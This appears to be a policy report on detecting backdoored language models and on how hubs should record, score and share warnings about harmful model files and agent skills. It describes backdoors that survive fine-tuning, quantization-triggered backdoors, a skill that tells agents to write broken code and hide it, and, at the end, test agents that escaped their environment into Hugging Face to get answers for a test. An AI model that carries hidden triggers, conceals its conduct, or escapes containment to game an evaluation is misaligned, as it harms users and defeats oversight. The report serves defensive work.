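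Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on models memorising their training data. When the scanner prompts a backdoored model with special markers from its chat template, the model often repeats fragments of the attacker's examples, including the trigger. The scanner picks out promising strings and tests them. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable. The scanner often needs only part of the trigger.

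Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported a low false-positive rate. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites figures for what appears to be the same scanner, which detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code can produce a different program each time, and Matsuoka notes that the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six such models. Microsoft has not tested the scanner on models that handle images or sound, and the scanner can't check a model whose weights are private.

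Khilar's own method checks a suspect model without running it. It subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then measures how strongly the difference affects each token. Any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, so the method compares the results with those from several harmless fine-tuned models. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 models with ordinary backdoors, though all of them had fewer than 400 million parameters.

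Khilar then tried to defeat the method by adding a penalty during training for the signal it measures. The method failed on both backdoors tested, and the backdoors still worked as well as before. An early version of the method also flagged two of six clean models because their training settings were different. Khilar fixed this by adjusting for the size of the weight changes, but honest publishers who use unusual training methods could still face a higher risk of false alarms.

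Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a test that does not assume the suspect model has memorised anything. They train a second, public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The second model never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. The team scored 5,180 test prompts in groups of ten and ranked the groups by this difference.

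The ranking scored 0.78 out of 1 for a backdoor that made the model quote Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, compared with 0.18 for a random order. It scored 0.40 for a copy of a well-known "sleeper agent" backdoor, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The output is a list of topics for a person to investigate, so it has no simple false-positive rate. The team also added a few groups of prompts related to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts, which may not be true for an obscure trigger.

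Some methods need only chat access to a model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts. The method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds on backdoored models and gave two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean ones. The false-alarm rate per model would be higher than the rate per round, since each model goes through many rounds.

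### Why most alerts could be false

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alerts if harmful models are rare. Suppose a hub has 2,000,000 models, of which 200 are harmful, and a scanner catches 95% of the harmful models and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would correctly flag 190 models and wrongly flag about 20,000, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be right. If each alert took an hour to check, ten people would need about a year to check them all. If the scanner wrongly flagged 0.01% of the harmless models instead, there would be about 200 false alerts, and roughly half of all alerts would be right.

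The same arithmetic applies to DITTO. In the team's test, about 93% of its alerts were correct, but roughly one in eleven files was malicious. With the same error rates, fewer than 2% of its alerts on the invented hub would be correct.

It is also hard to show that a scanner's false-positive rate is as low as 0.01%. As a rule of thumb, if a test on a random sample of clean files produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of files. ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 files, so its true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean models.

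A second scanner can reduce false alerts only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Qin and colleagues ran three scanners on a set of harmless files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and all three flagged every file.

A model scanned because users complained about odd behaviour is much more likely to be harmful than one picked at random. If half the models scanned were harmful, the scanner with the 1% false-positive rate would be right about 99% of the time.

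### How much evidence is enough

A scanner alert justifies a closer look. The hub could privately ask the publisher for an explanation, and a hospital could reasonably choose another model in the meantime. A company that has to keep using a suspect adapter could screen its prompts. *LoRAScan* (2026) reports blocking 98.49% of prompts with triggers while letting through 96.59% of clean ones. However, an alert alone doesn't justify telling the public that a model has a backdoor, since the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labels even clean models "suspicious".

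Provenance evidence shows where a file came from or how it changed. A mismatched hash or proof that someone hijacked an account justifies warning people that the file is not the developer's release and pointing them to the genuine one. This evidence doesn't show what the altered file does. If a model's training data included a poisoned dataset, the model needs testing, but the poison may have had no effect.

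A reproducible trigger is stronger evidence because others can see the harmful behaviour. The finder should identify the exact file and software settings, and run the prompt many times with and without the trigger, since a model's answers vary. They should also try unrelated phrases, because if many have the same effect, the finder has probably discovered a general weakness. A fine-tuned model should be compared with the original version, since fine-tuning did not cause the problem if both respond in the same way. A trigger that passes these checks would justify suspending downloads and warning known users while someone else repeats the test.

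If a second tester independently reproduces the finding, that justifies a public warning that names the file, permanent removal from the hub and a search for derivatives. The second tester should download the file separately, in case the finder's copy differs from the hub's. The hub therefore needs to keep a copy for investigators when it takes a model down.

The seriousness of the harm should also affect how quickly a hub acts. If a file appears to be stealing passwords, the hub should block it before anyone has replicated the finding, because a temporary block is easy to reverse, while a public accusation is much harder to take back.

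Some harmful models won't meet the trigger standard. An investigator might find the extra component of the signature backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, but be unable to activate it. A record of an attack would help, because replaying the attacker's input would set off the backdoor again. A model that favours one political party in every answer has no trigger. Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary evaluations to reveal this kind of bias fairly easily, so reviewers could instead look for a consistent difference from similar models.

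### Whether a record needs to allege malice

Replicating a trigger doesn't show who put it there or why. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural trojans" by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these as they would a planted backdoor. Some developers also add secret triggers to prove that a model is theirs, and Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using their own construction for this.

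Hidden behaviour can also be the publisher's policy. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for political censorship in Qwen2.5, a Chinese model. The ranking scored 0.54 on one of their two measures, higher than for the planted sleeper agent, but only 0.30 on the other. The method can show that a model treats certain topics differently, but not whether the publisher chose this, followed a legal requirement or failed to notice it.

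A public record should therefore describe what the file does, what triggers that behaviour and how it affects users, without alleging malice. Users need to stop using a model that leaks their files whether or not anyone intended the leak, and the definition of a harmful artifact doesn't depend on motive. If the publisher openly documents the behaviour, the dispute is about whether it harms users, and more technical testing won't settle that.

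Investigators still have to consider intent when deciding whether to contact the publisher first, since a malicious publisher could delete evidence. If they suspect deliberate sabotage, they also have good reason to examine the publisher's other models. They can make these decisions without publishing their suspicions. If they allege malice, they need separate evidence, such as a link to a server used in earlier attacks.

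### What a wrongly accused publisher should be able to do

False accusations can affect popular models. Qin and colleagues surveyed recent, widely downloaded repositories and found 21 pickle-based files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", the most popular of which had about 600,000 downloads a month. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains that Hugging Face displays the most severe label that any of its scanners assigns. A harmless model with a "Lambda" layer, which holds a developer's own code, can therefore appear as "Unsafe" because one scanner made a mistake.

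A publisher accused of planting a learned backdoor can't prove that none exists, so the accuser should have to support the claim. The publisher should receive enough evidence to repeat the test, and the channel should publish the publisher's reply alongside any public warning. If the publisher appeals, someone who did not make the finding should review it by a fixed deadline. If that reviewer can't reproduce the behaviour from the evidence, the channel should withdraw the warning.

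When a warning is withdrawn, the channel should send the correction to every person and tool that received the warning. Security teams may have copied the file's hash into their own block lists, where it will stay until someone tells them to remove it. The channel should also keep the old record visible, marked as withdrawn, and the hub should restore the model and its previous search ranking. These steps would help small publishers who could not afford to sue.

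Attackers can also appeal, just to keep a malicious model online longer. A block based on a replicated trigger should therefore stay in place during the appeal, while a block based only on a scanner alert should expire unless someone finds stronger evidence by a set deadline.

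## What a public record of a harmful artifact would contain

After testers confirm that a model has a backdoor, other people need to know whether they are using it and what to do. A public record could tell them this in eight fields: an identifier, the artifact's identity, the kind of harm, the conditions that trigger it, the grade of evidence, the affected derivatives, the recommended action, and the record's status and history. It would also need a severity rating. Identity and derivatives are the hardest fields to fill in because people often copy and alter models.

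### The easier fields

The identifier is a permanent number. Names are unreliable identifiers because a publisher can rename a repository and an attacker can upload the same weights under ten names. The identifier should not include the model's name, because a developer would then be permanently linked to a backdoor that someone else added to their model. If the problem also has a CVE ID, the record should list it so that people don't count the same problem twice.

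The kind of harm determines who has to respond. Code that runs when a file loads is a problem for whoever maintains the computer, while a learned backdoor mainly concerns whoever chose the model. The field for kind of harm has to accept more than one value, since the GGUF files that Düzgün studied combined malware with a malicious chat template.

The conditions are whatever has to happen before the artifact does harm, such as loading the file or giving the model a certain phrase. They let a user rule out some risks quickly. For example, a backdoor that makes an agent send files to a stranger can't work on a computer with no internet connection.

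The evidence grade shows whether the finding rests on provenance evidence, one tester's reproducible trigger or an independent replication. Readers can then decide for themselves how strong the evidence must be before they act.

The status shows whether the record is active, under appeal or withdrawn. The history dates each change to the record and the artifact. These dates matter because a publisher can change a file after some people have downloaded it, as Düzgün's attackers did with their templates.

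### Identifying the exact file

A matching hash is very strong evidence that a user has the harmful artifact, but the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that they don't. Many people run compressed models, which store each weight in fewer bits to fit on a smaller computer, and these won't match the original's hash.

Two honest publishers can compress the same model and get different files. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) compressed one model on two computers with different kinds of processor, using the same release of the same program. Three of the four compression formats produced files with different bytes, because of a small difference in how the program rounded numbers on the two computers. Changing one setting made the files match in all four formats.

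In principle, an investigator could check that a compressed file came from the model its publisher names by repeating the compression. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, and none recorded all the details needed to do this. The problem looks fixable, since they supplied the missing settings for four repositories from one publisher and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one kind of processor. But a match shows only that the file is a faithful copy, and if the original model has a backdoor, the copy may well have it too.

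The record should give separate hashes for the whole file, the weights and the chat template. If an attacker changes only the template, the hash of the whole file changes but the hash of the weights does not, so investigators can still recognise the model. This won't help if the attacker alters the weights.

The record also needs the artifact's location, which can be given as a package URL, a standard string containing a package's registry, publisher, name and, optionally, version. At the CVE Program's July forum, Aubrey Olandt recommended including package URLs in software bills of materials (lists of a product's components) to connect flaws with the products they affect. Package URLs can also point to models on Hugging Face. They are less useful for finding a copy that someone has renamed and saved on a laptop, so the record should also include hashes.

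### One backdoored model and 120 derivatives

Suppose an attacker publishes a backdoored base model, twenty people fine-tune it, and each fine-tuned model also appears in five compressed versions. That makes 1 + 20 + 100 = 121 files, all with different hashes. Checking files against a list that contains the base model's hash finds only one of them, while a search by lineage finds all 121 if every publisher has named the model they started from.

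Some of the 121 files may be harmless. If the backdoor survived in 12 of the 20 fine-tuned models and in all of their compressed versions, 73 files would be harmful: the original model, the 12 fine-tuned models and their 60 compressed versions. The other 48 would carry a warning for behaviour they don't have.

How often backdoors survive further training depends largely on how the attacker made them. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) trained backdoored models further on programming and mathematics. The persistence of two ordinary kinds of backdoor fell below 30% in every model, and often to zero in the larger ones. A backdoor the researchers designed to last kept 99–100% persistence. Another design, in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), makes a model reveal its system prompt. After fine-tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the attack still worked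 about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles almost as well as one without the backdoor (91.55% against 91.68%), so its users would have had no reason to suspect it.

Safety training is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reviews the best-known evidence, a 2024 study called *Sleeper Agents*. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in response to a trigger, and the models still did so after safety training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

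Compression seems even less likely to remove a backdoor. In the tests in *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time after compression to 8 bits per weight, and none of the defences tested worked on the compressed models. A clean scan of a compressed model is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

Compression can also activate a backdoor. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes models built to misbehave only after someone compresses them. The effect depended on the compression method, and in one translation model it largely disappeared under every 4-bit method tested. All the models had only about a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Even so, investigators can't assume a compressed version is harmless just because the original passed a test.

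The record should therefore put each derivative into one of three groups: behaviour reproduced, behaviour not reproduced, and not yet tested. The warning for an untested model should state only that it derives from a backdoored model, since it may not have the backdoor itself. Testing 120 models should be manageable because the investigators already know the trigger phrase, and running it through each model takes far less work than searching for an unknown one. A model that doesn't reproduce the behaviour shouldn't be listed as clean, though, because fine-tuning might have changed the trigger without removing the backdoor.

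### How well existing tools trace derivatives

Hugging Face lets publishers name a base model in the metadata of a model's page, but many entries are unreliable. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) filtered out models listed as their own parent and parents given only as file paths on someone's computer. Merged models have several parents, and the study kept only one per model to avoid counting merges repeatedly. A safety record should list every parent, because any of them could have passed on a backdoor.

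*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested how well the text on a model's page reveals the model's origin when the metadata is missing. A simple search for model names found the correct base model in 54.3% of 2,055 cases. A machine-learning method that used known links between models ranked the correct one first only 44.2% of the time. Both methods would presumably do better with the metadata.

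Real model families can be larger than the one in the invented example. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) studied 143 models descended from Qwen2.5-7B, many of them through merges, and some models in its data had incomplete lineage. Lineage records are most useful for reaching honest people who have built on a bad model, because an attacker who republishes their own backdoored weights will leave the lineage field blank.

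AI bills of materials are meant to give a fuller account of what went into a model. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how they extended SPDX, an international standard for software bills of materials, to cover datasets and the files produced during training. Publishers may still leave parts of it blank. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each, and the average completeness score was 54 out of 100.

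All of these bills had a package URL, as expected, since the tool starts from the model's name on the hub. Only 39% listed any datasets, so a warning about a poisoned dataset would miss most of the models trained on it. Only 211 bills had a meaningful description. The fields that Erfan and colleagues counted do not include the base model. Some of these gaps may come from the tool, since several fields were empty in every bill.

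Model signing lets people check whether a file is the one its developer released. The developer computes a hash of the file and signs the hash with a private key. *Sentry* (2025) explains how a public log of signatures lets anyone check the signature. OpenSSF's model signing specification covers all the files in a model's directory. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but people who download and run models still have to set up the checks themselves. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that few publishers sign models on Hugging Face and that platforms share no standard way of verifying them.

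Signing only the weights would not have stopped Düzgün's attackers from changing the template. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that signing and checking the entire release would reveal such changes, but that open hubs rarely do this. Every fine-tuned or compressed version also needs a new signature. As Liu and Tsai point out, that signature identifies who made the compressed file but doesn't prove that they compressed the original faithfully. Signing is therefore a good way to clear a developer whose name an attacker has used, but it can't trace a backdoor through a family of models.

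The OSV format is the most practical way to distribute the record. Several large databases of open-source vulnerabilities already publish in it, as does OpenSSF's collection of malicious packages, so many scanning tools can read it. It has fields for affected versions, other identifiers and the date a record was withdrawn. It has no standard way to indicate that a record also covers every model derived from the one listed, so the channel would have to list derivatives one by one or add its own field.

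### Why CVSS scores fit badly

CVSS is designed to score flaws that an attacker could exploit in a product, so it's unclear how to score a product that an attacker has already tampered with. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) gives the formula for version 3.1. The base score is the sum of an exploitability score and an impact score, rounded up. Exploitability is 8.22 multiplied by four values, which represent how the attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether the attacker needs a login and whether a victim has to do something.

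Two analysts could give different scores to a backdoor that makes an email agent leak its user's files. The first might reason that the attacker only has to send an email containing the trigger. Exploitability is then 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The second might reason that the victim first has to download the model and run it locally, and that the attack works only if the trigger gets through intact. That gives 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62, or 1.05. Both agree that the impact is a total loss of confidentiality, which adds 3.60. The first analyst's score is 7.5, or "high", and the second's is 4.7, or "medium".

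Similar problems arise with other attacks on AI. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) found that version 3.1 has no direct way to represent an agent stuck in a loop or an attack that runs up a victim's bill. Analysts have to approximate, and quite different attacks get similar scores. The study considers version 4.0 better suited to such systems, but analysts scoring a backdoored model would still have to decide whether the attack starts with the download or with the trigger.

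A useful severity rating needs three pieces of information. The first is reach, the number of people and systems using the artifact or its derivatives. Download counts alone are a poor guide, as the inflated figures for the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter showed, so the record should state where its estimate comes from.

Trigger likelihood needs two estimates, one for accidents and one for attacks. A strange phrase may never occur by chance, but an attacker can easily put it in an email if the model reads email from strangers. The attacker's skill matters less for triggering a backdoor, because most of the skilled work is over before the model is published and anyone who learns the trigger can use it. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) notes that a rating method from OWASP, a software security foundation, takes skill into account while CVSS does not.

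The harm an artifact can do often depends most on the permissions of the system using the model. The same backdoor might do nothing in an offline chatbot but empty a bank account through an agent that can make payments. The record's writers can't know every user's setup, so they should publish reach and trigger likelihood and let users account for their own systems' permissions. CVSS also has optional settings for local conditions, but the score most people see leaves them out.

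Publishing the separate answers should also make the rating easier to check. At the July forum, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said that AI models assess severity better when they judge each CVSS question against set criteria than when they produce a score directly.

### What to do when there is no patch

Palo Alto Networks argues that, with AI attacks, we can no longer assume a patch or a settings change will resolve the threat. This is true of patches, but changing settings can still help a great deal. The record should recommend one or more of four actions.

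- **Withdraw** the artifact. The hub stops new downloads and users stop running their copies.
- **Replace** it with an earlier version or a different model. This works well when an attacker has hijacked an account and older versions are intact. Users should check the lineage of the replacement, which might descend from the same backdoored model.
- **Retrain** from a clean starting point, leaving out any poisoned data. Fine-tuning the affected model isn't a safe substitute, because a backdoor designed to last can survive it.
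- **Restrict** what the model can do. A company that can't replace a model overnight can cut off its access to files and the internet, or stop feeding it text from strangers.

None of these undoes harm already done. If a model file ran malware when it loaded, the computer's owner has to treat the machine as compromised and change any passwords stored on it.

### What FLARE-AI offers as a starting point

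The closest existing template for such a record is a reporting form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The number of fields varied from 7 on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on MITRE's. Developers complained that they needed to know a model's version and how the reporter had accessed it, but most forms collected only its name.

Longpre and colleagues built a reporting form with six required fields and up to 30 in total, which shows reporters only the questions relevant to their case. It produces a machine-readable file that the reporter can send to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. Severity and prevalence are separate fields. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. These researchers asked for an "unknown"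 option on questions they might not be able to answer. A record of a harmful artifact would need the same option, especially for derivatives.

These sessions improved the form but did not test whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future work, along with the main difficulty here, flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data.

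Their sample report, about a researcher who extracted part of the weights of OpenAI's models, shows why the identity field has to be exact. The affected-system field names GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the description gives results for two other models, ada and babbage. A reader can sort this out, but software that sends automatic warnings would rely on the field. A report is also only one person's account, so a public record has to add file hashes, independent test results, a list of derivatives and a history of corrections.

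### A sample record

This record is invented, as are the model, its publisher and the test results. It uses the family of 121 files described above.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | HAR-2026-0042. No CVE ID. |
| Artifact identity | Harbour-7B, a language model. Package URL: `pkg:huggingface/example-publisher/harbour-7b@3f9c1e`. SHA-256 hashes, shortened here: whole file 8d41…, weights 52ce…, chat template b07e…. |
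| Kind of harm | Learned backdoor. When an agent uses the model, the model tells it to send the user's files to an outside address. |
| Conditions for harm | A short English phrase in the input, and an agent with access to files and the internet. The behaviour appeared in 94 of 100 runs with the phrase and in none of 100 runs without it, at default settings. |
| Evidence grade | Independently replicated. Two teams downloaded the file separately and got the same result. The record makes no claim about who planted the backdoor or why. |
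| Affected derivatives | 120 known. Testers reproduced the behaviour in 12 of 20 fine-tuned models and did not reproduce it in 8. Nobody has yet tested the 100 compressed versions, of which 60 come from the 12 and 40 from the 8. Other derivatives may exist. |
| Severity | Reach: about 3,000 downloads according to the hub, not independently checked. Trigger likelihood: very low by accident, high if strangers can send text to the model. Consequences: serious for an agent with access to files and the internet, minor for an offline chatbot. |
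| Recommended action | Withdraw the model and the 12 confirmed derivatives. Replace them with models from another family. Until then, cut off their access to files and the internet, and do the same for untested derivatives. Anyone who fine-tuned Harbour-7B should retrain from a different base model. Check network logs for unexpected transfers. |
| Status and history | Active. 3 November 2026: first report. 5 November: hub suspended downloads. 12 November: second team replicated the finding. 13 November: record published. 20 November: results for fine-tuned models added. The publisher has not replied or appealed. |

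## What would be shared in confidence and what withheld

The invented record for Harbour-7B gives the trigger only as "a short English phrase". The testers know the exact words, and anyone else who learned them could steal files from systems that still run the model. A channel therefore needs a way to share some information privately with people who can act on it. It also needs a place for suspicions too weak for a public record, such as a website that may be feeding poisoned text to several developers.

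### The signals a group could share

Security teams already exchange indicators such as file hashes and internet addresses. Krawczyk and colleagues argue that AI needs additional indicators, including suspicious model weights, unusual patterns in datasets and altered training scripts. Failed attacks and odd behaviour by agents would also be worth sharing. Often, the organisation that has this information isn't the one that needs it most.

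| Signal | Who usually holds it | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes and uploader accounts | Hubs and security companies | Anyone who downloads models or skills, and other hubs |
| Suspected poisoning sources, such as a website or a contractor's dataset | Model developers and researchers | Other developers who train on the same data |
| Trigger patterns | The finder and the testers | Hubs that test derivatives, and companies that screen prompts |
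| Tampering with a training pipeline | The developer under attack | Developers with the same tools or suppliers |
| Failed attempts | Whoever blocked the attack | Other likely targets |
| Odd agent behaviour traced to an artifact | Companies that run agents | The artifact's registry and its other users |

A developer that finds poisoned text on a website can protect itself by dropping the site from its training data, but other developers may later collect the same text.

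A report needs enough detail for its recipients to tell whether it concerns them. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) asked twelve specialists what they would want in a reporting form, then designed one. ETSI, a European standards body, later chose the form as the basis for a standard. It describes a weakness separately from an incident, because one weakness can cause several incidents. Three of its fields cover where the system's data, weights and code came from, which a recipient would need to know to trace a harmful artifact.

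Another field records whether the incident could affect other AI systems, for instance because they rely on the same dataset. Recipients will want this information most, but it is hard to provide. When three of the researchers filled in the form for the same five incidents, their answers overlapped by 0.71 on average, where 1 means complete agreement. They disagreed about this field, among others. ChatGPT's answers overlapped with theirs by only about 0.55, so a person should check any form that a model fills in.

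The form has gaps for this purpose. Its definition of an AI security incident requires actual harm, so a failed attack would not count, although the weakness behind it could still have an entry. The form also doesn't yet cover agents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report about a compromised agent should include: the tools the agent could use and did use, what it read and wrote, and who or what gave it the task. With these details, an investigator can distinguish a malicious skill from a harmless one that the agent misused after reading a malicious email.

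Some companies will not want to share all this. Early readers of the form that Bieringer and colleagues designed complained that it asked for facts they didn't know or would not send outside the company. The form lets reporters stay anonymous, which may help, but nobody can ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone might attack a company just to make it file a report containing its secrets. They distinguish the evidence a company should keep from the part it should disclose. A sharing group could apply this distinction by circulating short summaries and leaving full logs with the company that recorded them.

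Those logs may not last. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, which could be too short if an attacker compromises an agent gradually. A company that hears about a malicious skill seven months after running it may no longer be able to check what the skill did. This is a good reason to share a credible suspicion early rather than wait for a finished public record.

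### Whether bad behaviour leaves anything to match

Some security specialists doubt that lists of indicators can work for AI agents. CSO Online's *Why some security fixes never reach your vulnerability dashboard* (2026), written by a Manifold Security researcher who studies agent skills, describes a skill called derp that tells an agent to write broken code, offer broken fixes and hide what it is doing. The skill contains no malware and makes no network connections, so a scanner that looks for malicious patterns finds nothing. The article also covers 30 skills from one ClawHub author that do useful work but quietly enrol the user's agent in an outside network. If the registry removes them, the same instructions can return a week later under another name. Jacob Krell bases his case for SAFE on a similar doubt.

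The objection is strongest against tools that try to recognise a new harmful skill, and much weaker once somebody has found one. The derp skill is a text file, so anyone with its hash can search for exact copies and delete them. The 30 skills share an author, and they make the agent contact an outside server every four hours to ask for tasks. A company can search its network logs for that server's address, which works until the operator changes it.

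Defenders can match several other signals. A developer can compare a training script with the approved version. Defenders can identify a poisoned dataset by its name and location, though the models trained on it may show no obvious connection to it. They can also use a known trigger to test any copy of the model, even one whose hash has changed.

Rewritten skills and altered models are harder to match. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest similarity hashing, which gives similar files similar fingerprints. Analysts already use it on malware, but the paper is a review and does not test it on malicious models. When an attacker has modified something legitimate, a match could also be the original. For example, a search for files similar to the malicious copy of the presentation skill would probably return the genuine skill too. The technique therefore looks more useful for finding files to test than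 for deciding which ones to block.

The objection does hold when nobody knows the trigger, and when the harm comes from a combination of harmless parts. In *MCPThreatHive*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) describe chains of tools in which each tool is legitimate, but text that passes through one leads the agent to misuse another. Such a chain contains no single file to put on a list. They add that the Model Context Protocol does not require tool descriptions to be signed or fixed to a version. A hash recorded during an audit may therefore later match nothing. They also report that MISP and OpenCTI, two established platforms for sharing indicators, have no built-in support for threats that work by influencing a model's reasoning. Their paper presents a rival platform, but MISP and OpenCTI were indeed designed for threats to networks and computers.

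For these cases, CSO Online proposes identifiers based on behaviour, such as where an agent sends data and which services it joins. These identifiers would still apply after an attacker renamed a skill, but they would also match many harmless skills, since a legitimate backup tool sends files to an outside server too. They would therefore help an analyst investigate unusual activity but would be a poor basis for automatic blocking.

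### When publishing a trigger does more harm than good

Publishing a backdoor's trigger lets users test their copies of the model, including derivatives that no record lists. It also lets anyone attack the copies that remain in use. Which effect is larger depends on how many users would act and how many attackers would use the trigger.

Suppose 1,000 systems run a backdoored model and accept text from strangers. After a public warning with file hashes but no trigger, the owners of 600 systems remove the model. Publishing the trigger too would lead the owners of another 200 to remove it, because they could then test derivatives the warning didn't list. The last 200 systems would keep running the model either way.

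Suppose also that the people who already know the trigger would attack 2% of the exposed systems in a year, and that publication would raise the rate to 10%. Publishing the trigger would prevent 200 × 2% = 4 attacks on the owners who act on it and add 200 × (10% − 2%) = 16 on those who don't. The yearly total would rise from 8 to 20, so the channel should withhold the trigger.

More generally, let *A* be the number of extra systems whose owners act because of the trigger, and *R* the number that stay exposed. If *p* is the attack rate without publication and *q* the rate with it, publishing reduces attacks when

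*A* × *p* > *R* × (*q* − *p*)

In the example *A* and *R* are equal, so publishing helps only if it less than doubles the attack rate. But if attackers already use the trigger widely, and publishing would raise the rate only from 8% to 10%, it prevents 16 attacks and adds 4. Evidence that attackers are using a trigger is therefore a strong reason to publish it.

Nobody has good figures for these rates. VulnCheck's refrigeration controller case suggests that copying can be fast, and a trigger phrase is easier to copy than most attacks on software. But an attacker has to find systems that run the affected model, and many will not advertise which model they use.

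Publishing a trigger is easier to justify when the supplier can recall copies. If the supplier could first remove the model from all but 20 systems, publication would add at most 20 × 8% = 1.6 attacks a year, which might be acceptable if it let outsiders verify the finding. Ordinary software works roughly like this, because updates keep reducing the number of exposed machines, and coordinators such as CERT/CC can set a publication date in advance. No one can recall downloaded weights, so the 200 systems might stay exposed for years, and no one can take back a published trigger. The channel should therefore withhold triggers by default and review each decision at set intervals instead of setting a fixed deadline for publication.

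Withholding the trigger means that outsiders have to trust the testers, and people with unlisted derivatives can't test those models themselves. The hub can reduce the second problem by running the trigger through every derivative it hosts, and an independent laboratory could test files that users send in. The accused publisher needs the trigger to repeat the test, and sharing it with them adds little risk because a guilty publisher already knows it.

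A withheld trigger may not stay secret, either. Attackers can learn which model to examine from a public warning that names the file, and Microsoft's scanner can recover some triggers from a model's weights alone. An attacker with a similar tool might find the trigger without a leak. Withholding it therefore mainly gives users time to remove the model.

### Three tiers

Who should receive a piece of information depends on who could use it to reduce harm and what an attacker could gain from it. This suggests three tiers, which roughly match the CLEAR, AMBER and RED labels of the Traffic Light Protocol.

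The public tier suits information that is of little use to attackers but helps people the channel cannot identify. It includes the whole public record, with the trigger described only in general terms. Most people who download models belong to no sharing group, so anything they need to protect themselves has to be public.

The members' tier is for signals that are useful but unconfirmed, or that would alert an attacker to an investigation if published. These include suspected poisoning sources, failed attempts, other uploads by a suspicious account and the addresses of servers under investigation. The tier also allows quick warnings. CSO Online reports that a malicious version of the password manager Bitwarden's command-line tool was available for about 90 minutes on 22 April 2026. The CVE ID followed about nine days later. A sharing group could circulate the hash of a malicious model file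 or skill on the first day, while testers prepare the public record.

Unconfirmed signals can harm innocent publishers, who may lose users without learning why. Entries in this tier therefore need the same expiry dates and corrections as blocks based on scanner alerts. Each organisation the group admits also raises the chance that a member will leak information or turn out to be an attacker.

For this reason, triggers belong in a third tier, shared only with affected parties: the hubs that host the model, the companies known to run it, its publisher and the people testing it. Stolen passwords, full logs and details of a victim's training pipeline belong in this tier too. A stolen password should go only to the service that can cancel it and to the account's owner.

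Pustozerova and colleagues similarly propose varying the detail in a report depending on whether it is for the public, people reproducing the incident or a court. Information should also be able to move between tiers. For example, a trigger should become public once attackers use it widely, and a suspected poisoning source once testers confirm it.

### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers that would help them pass a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The attack did not begin with a harmful artifact that OpenAI had downloaded, so it can't show whether a channel for such artifacts would work. It is still a useful case for studying how information flows, because both companies published detailed accounts.

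Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI revised its earlier public account as the investigation continued. The date Hugging Face cut off the agents' access also comes from Dubach.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. |
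| 27 June | OpenAI's responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop. |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal package server. It reported the software flaw to the server's maker, JFrog. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. |
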